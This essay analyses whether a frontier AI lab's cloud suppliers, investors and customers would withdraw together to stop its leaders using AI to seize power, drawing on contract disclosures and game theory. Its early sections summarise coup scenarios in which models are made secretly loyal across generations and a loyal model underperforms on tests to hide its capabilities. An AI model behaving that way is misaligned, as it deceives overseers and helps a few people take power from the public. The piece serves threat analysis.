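# Would a Rogue AI Lab's Partners Withdraw Together? Collective Action among Cloud Providers, Investors and Customers

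## The argument that partners would stop a rogue lab

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that builds the most capable AI models. Some researchers fear that the leaders of one could use its models to seize control of a country. One answer is that no lab could get that far alone. It rents computers from cloud providers, raises money from investors and earns revenue from customers, and these partners could cut it off. That would work only if enough of the partners, many of whom are rivals, left at once and none stayed to take the business the others had given up.

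Below, a rogue lab is a frontier lab whose leaders use its AI to seize power unlawfully, or visibly prepare to. A partner withdraws when it decides to stop supplying, funding or buying from the lab as a sanction.

### How a lab's leaders could seize power

To stage a coup, officers have always had to win over soldiers, and afterwards the new rulers have needed civil servants, businesses and workers to carry on. Some rulers who took power in a coup later lost it because they lacked this cooperation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher gives the example of Ghana, where soldiers took power and later handed it back because so much of society was dissatisfied with how they governed.

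Davidson wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, an institute that studies AI strategy. Its central claim is that sufficiently advanced AI removes a leader's need for human cooperation, because AI systems can replace the soldiers, officials and engineers whom the leader would otherwise have to persuade. The systems might obey one person, either openly or in secret while appearing to serve the institution that uses them. Alternatively, a few people might keep the strongest capabilities in weapons design, strategy and hacking for themselves.

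In rough outline, the secret version begins when a company's chief executive replaces research staff with AI systems that follow orders, then tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation does the same to its successor, until secretly loyal systems reach the armed forces. In another Forethought scenario, which bypasses the existing army, a company automates its own work and takes in trillions of dollars from customers and investors, who do not yet have any clear reason to object. It builds factories and general-purpose robots, and has the robots make armed drones when the government tries to break it up.

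Both scenarios assume AI that outperforms top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power. Davidson also thinks a company faces obstacles that a president does not, because it has to hide what it is doing, while a president can demand loyal systems in public with some claim to legal authority. A test invented five years later could expose a hidden loyalty in one of the company's old models. A real military would also use hundreds of different AI systems, with contractors checking the designs. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, by any route, at about 10%, and called the number "very made up".

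### What a lab needs from outsiders

A lab's largest need is compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. Training a model takes many chips for a long time, and the finished model needs chips for every answer it gives. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of this capacity from hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centres), mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. In the interview *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's Krishna Rao calls the compute the company buys "the lifeblood of our business". A lab must pay much of the bill before a new model earns anything, so it also needs capital from investors, and it needs revenue to keep them willing to provide more.

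*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, shows most clearly how much labs depend on their partners. It argues that a lab that moved abroad against the government's wishes would lose its competitive position without American data centres, chip supplies, bank accounts and investors, unless it was already extremely far ahead. Much the same should hold for a lab that stayed in the US and lost its partners. However, a lab with a very large lead, which might keep its position, is also the kind that worries Forethought most.

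Forethought's account overlooks that AI systems replacing a company's staff still run on chips, many of which are in data centers owned by other companies. A chief executive who no longer depends on engineers may therefore depend more on a cloud provider such as Amazon.

Investors have less power than suppliers over a lab, at least once it has raised its money. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, reports that Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general matters after its November 2026 share listing, although an independent trust can appoint most of the directors. Outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders on those matters. They can refuse to buy new shares, but selling their existing shares to someone else takes no money out of the company.

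### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for relying on partners is as follows:

1. The lab cannot carry on without its partners.
2. The partners would learn of the attempt.
3. Each partner would prefer that the attempt fail.
4. The partners would withdraw together, and nobody would take their place.
5. They would do so before the lab could manage without them.

If all this is true and the lab's leaders can see it, they have little reason to try, so the argument is as much about deterring an attempt as stopping one. But it requires all five premises to hold. If each had a four-in-five chance of holding, independently of the rest, all five would hold about one time in three. They are probably not independent, since a slow attempt gives partners longer both to find out and to agree, but the calculation gives some idea of how confident one would have to be in each.

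The next sections examine whether partners would want the attempt to fail and whether they would withdraw together. Partners would also have to act in time, because even a united withdrawal would achieve nothing once the lab no longer needed them.

Forethought offers a reason to think that partners would want the attempt to fail. Nobody knows in advance who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have an interest in making a seizure of power impossible, and a coalition of them might preserve safeguards that one leader wanted to remove. This seems right, but the argument weakens once everyone can see which lab is ahead. An investor with a large stake in that lab, or a supplier that expects to do well under its leaders, then no longer has uncertainty about who would take power as a reason to oppose it.

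### Whether rivals would combine

A public dispute in August 2026 touched on what could restrain a dominant AI lab. Gavin Baker, chief investment officer of Atreides Management, said on the *All-In* podcast that people he trusted had told him about a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had supposedly said that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point" (Benzinga, *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World*). Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, also denied it. Baker thanked Douglas for setting the record straight, but added that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard versions of the story and believed them.

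The dispute was about market dominance and regulation, and a lawful monopoly differs from a coup, but the two sides trust different restraints. Baker, who trusts customers, expects businesses to adopt open-source models to avoid depending on one vendor, according to Shortform's (2026) summary of the episode. That would leave frontier models with 65–85% of the economic value but only a fifth of the volume. Amodei replied that AI "structurally" tends to concentrate power because of how performance grows with scale. On this view, open models only shift some of that power towards whoever has the most compute and chips, and fair institutions must constrain it.

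Neither restraint involves partners withdrawing together. The customers Baker describes each spread their orders to protect themselves, and they still buy from the frontier labs. A second supplier would make it easier for a customer to leave a rogue lab, but it would not make the customer want to leave.

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* offers "coalescability", its term for actors' propensity to combine against a common threat, as a reason for hope. It argues that Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan all expanded faster than their opponents could organise, but failed once they slowed down and gave threatened states time to form coalitions. Even the United States and the Soviet Union fought on the same side. The essay cites Meta's price-cutting and a joint stand by large AI companies on open models as early signs of a similar reaction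 to Anthropic.

The wartime example is less reassuring than it seems, because the Soviet Union joined Germany's enemies only after Germany invaded it in June 1941. Until then, it sold Germany grain and oil. A cloud provider with a profitable contract may likewise not think a rogue lab is harming it until very late.

The essay also gives the main objection to its own hope that partners would stop a rogue lab, which is that an actor can become unstoppable by reaching "escape velocity", the point at which its power sustains itself, before others can recognise the threat, coordinate and respond. It estimates that a lab could go from normal company to hegemon in under four years, and that a ten-year transition would be much less likely to produce a hegemon. A commenter adds that copies of one company's AI can probably coordinate better than AIs from different companies can, which would favour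 the lab over any coalition of its rivals.

As evidence of speed, the essay cites Anthropic's annualised revenue, which rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months. This growth does not show a lab escaping its partners. The revenue came from customers, and earning it took compute that Anthropic largely rents, some of it from the parent company of a rival lab on ninety days' notice, according to the newsletter *The Highlander Doesn't Own the Highlands*. In the short run, fast growth may deepen a lab's dependence. Speed is a stronger concern at a later stage, when a lab could use AI to build its own factories and chips.

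### Free riding, backfilling and two games

Even if every partner wants the attempt to fail, they may face a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all acted, but each does better by leaving the others to act. Benefiting from others' efforts without contributing is called free riding, as when a tenant never sweeps the shared stairs because the neighbours always do.

Backfilling means taking over the business that a withdrawing partner has given up. Suppose a brewery stops supplying a pub in protest at how the owner treats the staff, and a second brewery replaces it by the weekend. The second brewery does more than avoid a sacrifice, as a free rider would, because it gains new business and cancels the effect of the first brewery's withdrawal.

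Game theorists use two models for situations like these. In a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the other player does, each player does better by not cooperating, although both would be better off if both cooperated. For example, two shops on the same street would both like to close on Sundays, but each does better by opening, either to take customers from a closed rival or to avoid losing them to an open one. So both open, and a promise to close changes little, because each shop would gain by breaking it.

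In an assurance game, each player wants to act if enough others do, and not otherwise. Suppose a car is stuck in the snow and it takes four people to move it. Pushing alone would achieve nothing, but any of the neighbours would gladly join three others. Nobody pushing and everybody pushing are both stable outcomes, and a shout of "on three" may be enough to move the group from the first to the second.

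In a military coup, each soldier's choice depends partly on what he expects the others to do. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, said on AXRP that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters with a tenth of the army can therefore succeed if the remaining soldiers believe that everyone else has joined the coup. One tactic is to gather the senior officers and announce that they have all agreed, expecting that nobody will object. A rogue lab could try the same tactic on its partners, and would only have to convince each of them that the others were staying.

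### Three failures that look alike

A failed withdrawal looks much the same from outside whatever caused it, because the data centres keep running and the customers keep paying. It may be that no partner wants to leave, because they doubt the accusation, like the lab's leaders or hope to share in the gains. Each partner may be willing to leave but waiting for the others to go too. Or some may leave while others stay and profit by taking over the business they gave up.

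One way to tell these reasons for staying apart is to ask what a partner would do if it learned that all the others had left. A partner that had stayed only because it didn't want to leave alone would leave too. A partner that stayed for profit would have more reason to stay, because its services would be scarcer and it could charge more. A partner that did not want the attempt to fail would stay even without extra profit. Free riders are harder to place, because they want the lab stopped but hope somebody else will do it. They might leave if they saw that only their own supply kept the lab going.

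The remedies also differ, and the wrong one can do harm. A public pledge to leave on a certain date helps partners who are waiting for one another, but it also lets anyone hoping to take over their business know when it will become available. Deterring those replacements takes a penalty or some other loss larger than the profit they would make. If partners do not want to leave at all, neither pledges nor better coordination will help, and somebody has to change their minds or their interests.

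### What partners could agree had happened

Partners can only coordinate a response to an event if they agree that it has happened. An open attempt to seize power, with leaders defying a court or drones over the capital, would be obvious, but by then it may be too late for cancelling contracts to make a difference. If the attempt is hidden, partners have nothing to respond to. Forethought points out that a secretly loyal model could follow its leader's instructions to underperform in tests, so outsiders would not even know how capable the lab had become.

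The disputed attempt falls between these cases. The leaders deny everything, or say that what they are doing is lawful and the government has approved it. The accusation may well come from a competitor, which gives everyone else a reason to discount it. The Baker quarrel was a mild example, and no sensible partner would have cancelled a contract over it. The company flatly denied a second-hand report, and then, as Kahn records, the podcast's co-host David Sacks complained that Amodei had not addressed the alleged remark himself.

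OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is a more serious case. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker notes that exactly what happened is still contested three years later. Nobody was trying to seize a country, but staff and investors on whom the lab depended did act together within days, and they sided with the chief executive against the board that was supposed to check him.

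Private suspicion would not be enough for partners to withdraw together either. Each partner has to know that the others have seen the same evidence and interpreted it the same way. The officers in Davidson's silent meeting lack that knowledge. Evidence that clear will probably come late, once a lab has started to act more boldly. The partners have the most leverage earlier, while the lab still needs their chips and money and has done little that anyone could prove.

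## What the contracts show each partner would lose or gain

A partner's readiness to leave a lab depends partly on the contracts it has signed. Until late 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess at the terms. Anthropic's share listing made many of them public, because a company that sells shares to the American public must first file a registration statement (Form S-1) describing its main contracts, its owners and the risks it faces. OpenAI has not filed one, so outsiders know its terms mainly from what its suppliers choose to disclose. These two labs are discussed here because they have the best-documented ties to their partners of any frontier labs; neither is accused of trying to seize power.

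### Anthropic's largest supply contracts

Anthropic has made minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so it must pay each a set amount whether or not it uses the service. Its agreements with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, work differently. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the amounts and dates below for the three clouds, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the other terms.

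| Supplier | Amount | Period | Published grounds for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic may leave if Google commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic may leave if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | As with Amazon and Google; Anthropic may also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
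| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either company may leave on 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

The three minimums total $276.2 billion. They are part of about $900.9 billion in commitments, mostly for computing, that run as late as 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If Anthropic spends less with Google or Amazon than it promised, it must pay the difference.

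The published terms include very little about when the three cloud providers may leave Anthropic, though they include a good deal about when Anthropic may leave them. But a minimum commitment is a promise to pay for capacity that the supplier makes available, so a supplier that stopped providing it could not expect to keep being paid. If Amazon left now, it would give up most of $110 billion.

Amazon would also need a legal ground to withdraw, and mere suspicion would not be enough. Without a legal ground, Amazon would be in serious breach, and Anthropic could sue it for damages. Anthropic could also end the contract, which would free it from its minimum spending commitment and let it spend the money with Google or Microsoft instead.

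### SpaceXAI can leave without giving a reason

SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, which compete with Anthropic's Claude, and also rents out computing capacity. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Later agreements raised the maximum to $120.5 billion. Zinner reports that payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026.

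Even this supplier cannot leave quickly yet, because of the agreements' initial periods. According to the timetable in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which is based on the filing, SpaceXAI could be out of one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May.

SpaceXAI's departure would hurt Anthropic. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year in total, while a year of SpaceXAI compute at full delivery would cost about $37 billion. This comparison exaggerates SpaceXAI's share of the actual machines, because Anthropic may spend more than its minimums and pays significantly more for short-term compute than for comparable capacity on long contracts. Even so, three months at the full SpaceXAI rate would cost nearly as much as the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on all compute and infrastructure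 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2027, SpaceXAI will probably come as close as any single supplier to being pivotal, meaning that its withdrawal alone would decide whether the lab can carry on.

Musk has said that SpaceX may reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. If the contract gave SpaceX that right, it would be the closest thing in the industry to a promise to withdraw from a rogue lab. But the passage of SpaceX's prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes gives only the price, the end date and the 90-day notice, and Zinner's account of Anthropic's filing doesn't mention such a right either. Musk has made claims about the deal before that were not in the prospectus. Campbell wrote in *Elon Musk’s Very Loud IPO Quiet Period* that Musk had posted details suggesting the agreement was less durable than advertised, and that investors noticed the omission. It seems safest to treat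 the remark about humanity as a statement of intent.

SpaceXAI can already leave for any reason or none with ninety days' notice, so a contractual right to reclaim the compute would mainly let it leave faster. Ninety days is a long time once a lab has begun to act openly. Musk also has a commercial motive to leave. He said the deal was short-term because "we might need the compute back", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. If SpaceXAI gave notice, Amazon and Google could not easily tell whether it had seen evidence against Anthropic or wanted the chips for Grok.

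### Grounds for stopping service at once

Cloud providers' standard terms allow a much faster exit. Amazon's customer agreement lets it suspend an account immediately on giving notice if it determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could expose Amazon to liability or breaks the agreement. Its acceptable use policy also forbids illegal activity. Preparing a coup would surely be grounds for suspension. Terms like these let the provider suspend service on its own judgement, leaving the customer to dispute the decision afterwards.

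A lab that promises $110 billion will have negotiated its own terms, though, and it has good reason to insist on narrow grounds for cutting it off and time to fix any breach. Even under the standard terms, Amazon would want strong evidence, because it might have to defend its decision in court against a well-funded customer. A cloud provider can see how much capacity a lab uses, but it ordinarily can't see what the lab asks its models to do. Companies can also disagree in good faith about acceptable use, which was the subject of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

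A quieter option for suppliers is to deliver late. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own computing needs, or those of other customers, ahead of Anthropic's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). A supplier with private doubts could let new capacity slip by six months and blame the construction firm. It would lose little and take a small legal risk, since its motive would be hard to prove. But other partners would not recognise the delay as a withdrawal, so it would not encourage them to withdraw too, and the machines already in service would keep running.

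### What OpenAI has promised, and to whom

OpenAI has promised more money to its largest suppliers than Anthropic has, but less is public about the terms. According to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), OpenAI has signed compute contracts worth $730.4 billion, a total that assumes it will reach each upper limit. Oracle accounts for about $300 billion and Microsoft for $250 billion. Amazon has $248 billion from the two labs together, including $110 billion from Anthropic, so about $138 billion comes from OpenAI.

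Most of these contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms. An outsider cannot tell whether Oracle could leave early at a modest cost or would owe OpenAI enormous damages. Microsoft and Amazon presumably cannot read Oracle's contract either, so a supplier deciding whether to withdraw would have to guess whether the others could afford to follow.

On 20 November 2026, Oracle said it had raised all the money it needed for its OpenAI contract through share and bond sales that month and financing from vendors, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). If Oracle withdrew, it would still owe its bondholders and have to find another tenant for data centres on this scale.

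### How much suppliers depend on the two labs

A supplier's backlog is the value of signed orders it has not yet delivered. *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business* (Mark, 2026) gives Oracle's backlog as $664 billion, so OpenAI's contract could make up as much as 45% of it. Amazon's cloud business reported a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September 2026. Sean puts Anthropic's minimum at 19% of that, and OpenAI's $138 billion would add roughly another 24%. These shares are upper estimates, because the contract values may include money the labs have already spent or capacity that the supplier does not yet count. Microsoft itself said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog.

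SpaceX reported that one unnamed customer supplied about $5.0 billion, or 34.5%, of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

Some smaller suppliers have little business apart from the labs. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the labs' largest commitments with the yearly revenue of the companies receiving them. The commitment was 9.9 times revenue for Oracle and 3,133 times revenue for Nscale, a young data-centre company. Shareholders watch this dependence closely. On 8 October, after the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearer $50 billion than the $70 billion investors had assumed, shares in the cloud company CoreWeave fell 8% and Oracle's fell 6%. A supplier's shares would probably fall much further if its chief executive cancelled such a contract.

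However, backlog overstates the loss if the supplier can rent the same machines to another customer. While compute is scarce, Amazon could refill much of the space or use it for its own models. A company that borrowed to build for one tenant has fewer options, especially if lenders turn cautious. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centres. He competes with those companies, so he is not neutral, but if he is even partly right, the smaller suppliers would be among the last to withdraw.

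### How the labs came to have several clouds

An exclusive supplier could stop a lab on its own. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider from 2019, and it would not have needed Amazon or Google to agree before cutting OpenAI off. It gave up this position in stages. In January 2025 it accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead of exclusivity. It gave up that right too in OpenAI's restructuring that October, while OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud. In 2026 Microsoft lost the sole right to host OpenAI's models for outside customers, and Amazon's cloud began to sell them. OpenAI also agreed to rent chips from Google Cloud, a direct competitor, The Information's Anissa Gardizy reported.

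Anthropic spread itself even more widely. Claude was the first frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds, according to a company announcement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. But Amazon remained Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner.

This was ordinary prudence for the labs, and it also stopped any one cloud from abusing its position. But it turned one company's decision into a collective action problem. Every large supplier can now reason that a lab it dropped would go elsewhere, and will often be right. Microsoft could not have reasoned that way about OpenAI in 2022.

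Suppliers offered Anthropic financing to win these contracts, which suggests they would be eager to replace a partner that withdrew. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic, offered up to $20 billion more and secured a ten-year cloud commitment, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. Google had bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March, and offered up to $20 billion of further financing. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as its chips reached delivery milestones. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, offered a line of credit to help Anthropic pay the rent on that equipment.

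Labs also competed for chips. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon's April investment valued Anthropic at $350 billion, although other investors had bought in at a $380 billion valuation in February and had since made offers at more than $800 billion. Anthropic may have accepted the lower price because it needed the chips. When compute is this scarce, suppliers can choose among customers, and a rogue lab would have to pay them more than well-behaved labs do because it would be a riskier customer.

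### Suppliers that are also shareholders, lenders and rivals

Anthropic says in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Each role gives a company a different reason to leave or stay.

Their shares in Anthropic give Amazon and Google a stronger reason to stay than the cloud contracts or anything else, because a withdrawal that brought Anthropic down would destroy most of the shares' value. After the listing Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%. At the offer price of $83 a share, Lichtenberg valued Amazon's stake at about $161 billion and Google's at about $147 billion. The minimum Anthropic must pay Amazon averages $11 billion a year, so Amazon's stake is worth nearly fifteen years of those payments. Google's is worth about nine years of its own minimum payments from Anthropic.

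However, a shareholder who expects a rogue lab's attempt to fail, followed by prosecutions and perhaps a government takeover, would do best to stop it early or sell. A shareholder who expects it to succeed has to trust leaders who have just broken the law to keep respecting property rights. Shareholders would probably worry about this less than they should, because the leaders would be reassuring them throughout.

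Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic, and a creditor usually wants the borrower to stay solvent. But Amazon may recover some of that money by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements, so this debt is a weaker reason for it to remain a partner. Money that a supplier has promised but not yet paid instead gives the lab a reason to behave, because the supplier can withhold it if the lab misses a condition.

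As distributors, the cloud providers sell Claude to their own customers and keep a fee. A provider that withdrew would lose that fee and might also lose some customers. For example, Google's customers could move to Amazon if Google stopped selling Claude and Amazon did not.

Partners have more reason to leave a lab if they compete with it or own part of a competitor. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the same businesses that buy Claude, and some of Anthropic's customers would go to Google if Anthropic faltered. Amazon would probably gain less because its own Nova models are weaker and would win fewer of those customers. Microsoft would benefit through OpenAI, of which it held about 27% after the October 2025 restructuring. So if Anthropic were the rogue lab, Microsoft would be more likely to leave early than Amazon, which also has a large stake in Anthropic. If OpenAI were the rogue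 lab, Microsoft would have the most to lose. The supplier with the closest ties to a lab, and therefore the most power to stop it, generally also owns the largest share of it.

### How fast a rival could backfill

If SpaceXAI left Anthropic and Google wanted the business, Google could not build a data centre in time to replace the lost capacity. Much of the capacity that companies have announced does not exist yet. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity that a lab has contracted from capacity with power, permits and working machines. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned.

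Anthropic's own schedule shows the same gap. About $213.8 billion of its commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or a building, or include a right to terminate. Cape Fear Advisors calculated from the filing that Anthropic expected to pay only about $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027. SpaceXAI, whose contract is the easiest to cancel, can give notice from January, so for much of 2027 Anthropic could lose that supplier before the planned replacements arrived.

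A lab also cannot simply move its models from one kind of chip to another, because Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and the processors from Nvidia and AMD need different software. Anthropic is unusually well placed to switch. It has spent years building software that distributes work across all four kinds of chip, as *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes. A lab that relies mainly on one kind would take longer to recover from a provider's withdrawal.

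The quickest way to replace lost compute is to take machines from other users. Google could supply Anthropic within weeks by reassigning chips from Gemini or declining to renew other customers' contracts. This would annoy those customers and hold back Google's own models, so Google would want a high price. Anthropic has shown it will pay a high price. In the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute, about half of its total spending on compute and infrastructure, at rates well above those in its long-term contracts.

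A rogue lab might not need to replace all the computing power it lost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers, while its compute and infrastructure cost about $9 billion in total, based on Zinner's figure of 55% of revenue. Most of the rest went on research and training new models. A lab that lost half its computing power could therefore pause training and still serve every customer, or drop its least profitable customers and continue some research. Either choice would slow its leaders down, perhaps by enough to matter, but partners would have to remove far more than half to stop them.

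On balance, scarcity supports the case for relying on partners, at least for the next year or so. If one of the largest suppliers left, the others could probably replace what it provided, at a price, but nobody could quickly replace two or three that left together. So it matters a great deal whether suppliers believe that others will leave with them.

Anthropic is also trying to rely less on the large clouds. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, it leases chips in dedicated data centres where outside partners secure the land and power and run the site. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five-year leases. As these sites open, Amazon, Google and Microsoft will lose some leverage over Anthropic. Some of that leverage will pass to equipment lessors such as Broadcom and to the companies running the buildings, which are less likely to compete with Anthropic's models and may have fewer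 other tenants.

### Customers can leave today

Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay its suppliers for years, but many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that paid by usage. In June its customers were under contract to spend only about $10.8 billion more, less than two months of revenue at the next quarter's rate. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that accept fixed minimums over several years, and the more businesses accept, the more slowly its customers could leave.

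Customers face few legal obstacles to leaving, but more practical ones. A bank whose programmers use Claude all day must move them to another model, check that its software still works and perhaps pay more. Losing any one customer would usually matter little to Anthropic, so each can easily justify waiting. When computing is in short supply, a customer that leaves also frees capacity that Anthropic can sell to another.

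Amazon, Google and Microsoft could act for many customers at once. Lichtenberg reports that their marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. If all three stopped selling Claude, customers who buy it there would have to open accounts with Anthropic directly, and many would look at other models instead. This would require agreement among three companies instead of many thousands, though it might be unlawful for competitors to make one. If only one of them stopped, most of its Claude business would go to the other two.

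### Investors have already paid

Selling existing shares takes no money out of a lab. Amazon and Google also cannot use votes to restrain Anthropic. Their Class N stock carries no general vote, so they hold none of the 49.9% that the founders left to others. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Class N share generally becomes an ordinary voting share when its owner sells it to an unconnected buyer. Selling would therefore give votes to a new shareholder without threatening the founders' majority.

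Investors have leverage when a company needs new money, and Anthropic will have little need of it soon. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had received about $91.6 billion from its public offering, before expenses, and had sold another $26.0 billion of shares to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after expenses. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that, before the offering, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

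The proceeds, added to the $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments in Anthropic's third-quarter accounts, give roughly $249 billion. Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion under its commitments in the year to September 2027, and about $381 billion more by the end of 2030. If every customer left and revenue stopped, the money would cover those payments for around two and a half years. Salaries and other costs would shorten that, but Anthropic would not have to pay suppliers that had stopped delivering, and it could cancel some commitments. A customer boycott alone would have to be close to total and last well over a year before Anthropic ran out of cash. OpenAI's position could be quite different, but it has published no filing that would allow the same calculation.

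Suppliers can still withhold perhaps $70 billion of conditional financing from Anthropic, mostly Broadcom's line of up to $42 billion and Amazon's of up to $15 billion. They could have withheld more before the listing. Google paid about $10 billion for shares in November and AMD paid $2.5 billion, and each purchase reduced the financing Anthropic could request later. Anthropic now has that money in cash, so the suppliers can no longer withhold it.

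## Theory of a single decision to stay or leave

A partner that knows what its contract is worth still has to guess what leaving would achieve. If the lab carries on anyway, the partner has given up money for nothing. A simple model shows how this guess affects the decision. The model covers a single decision, so it leaves out the extra reasons firms have to keep a promise when they expect to deal with one another for years.

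### When leaving is worth the cost

Suppose a supplier believes that the lab's leaders are trying to seize power. It does better to leave if

p × H + F > G + B

where:

- G is the profit on the lab's contract that the supplier gives up by leaving.
- B is the extra profit it could make by staying and backfilling for suppliers that leave.
- H is the harm the supplier itself would suffer if the lab's leaders succeeded.
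- p is the chance that the supplier is pivotal, so that the lab fails if it leaves and carries on if it stays.
- F is the penalty it expects for having stayed, such as a fine or the loss of other customers.

The harm counts in the supplier's decision only in proportion to p, because a supplier whose exit changes nothing suffers the harm anyway. Harm to the public counts only to the extent that it hurts the supplier or its managers care about it.

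Rearranging the inequality gives a break-even chance of being pivotal, (G + B − F) ÷ H. The supplier should leave if it thinks its own chance is higher.

### An example with four suppliers

The contract sizes in this example are those Sean and Zinner report for Anthropic. The other figures are assumptions. Each supplier makes a 30% profit on its contract, would suffer $100 billion in harm and expects no penalty for staying. If it stays, it expects to gain a quarter of the other three suppliers' business. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

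| Supplier | Contract | Profit given up (G) | Backfilling profit (B) | Break-even chance without backfilling | Break-even chance with backfilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 121.3 | 36.4 | 20.7 | 36.4% | 57.0% |
| SpaceXAI | 120.5 | 36.2 | 20.7 | 36.2% | 56.9% |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 33.0% | 54.5% |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | 13.5 | 26.4 | 13.5% | 39.9% |

Now suppose the lab can manage with two suppliers but not with one, so three must leave to stop it. Google is pivotal only if exactly two of its three rivals leave. If each rival leaves with probability q, independently of the others, the probability that Google is pivotal is 3q²(1 − q). This is 37.5% if each rival is as likely to leave as to stay, and at most 44.4%, when q is two thirds. It falls to about 3% if q is one in ten, because the lab will almost certainly survive even if Google leaves, and to 24% if q is nine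 in ten, because the lab will probably fail even if Google stays.

Without backfilling, all four suppliers would leave if they thought their rivals were as likely to leave as to stay, though Google only narrowly. With backfilling, Google, SpaceXAI and Amazon would stay whatever value they gave q, since their break-even chances are all above 44.4%. A $20 billion penalty for staying would roughly cancel the profit from backfilling, so all four would again leave if they saw even odds of their rivals leaving.

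These results depend heavily on the $100 billion figure for harm, which nobody could estimate well. They also leave out shares in the lab. If stopping the lab destroyed Amazon's stake, worth about $161 billion at the offer price, Amazon would lose more than the $100 billion of harm it avoided, so it would have no reason to leave, however likely it was to be pivotal. This matters less if the lab could carry on under new leaders and its shares kept most of their value.

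### What would change the answer

If the lab cannot run without one supplier, p is 1 for that supplier and 0 for the rest. SpaceXAI may be close to this position in 2027. It would compare the full $100 billion with $56.9 billion and leave, without guessing what Google or Amazon would do. The other three would stay unless the penalty for staying exceeded their profits. An indispensable supplier therefore removes the collective action problem, but the lab then needs to persuade only one company to stay.

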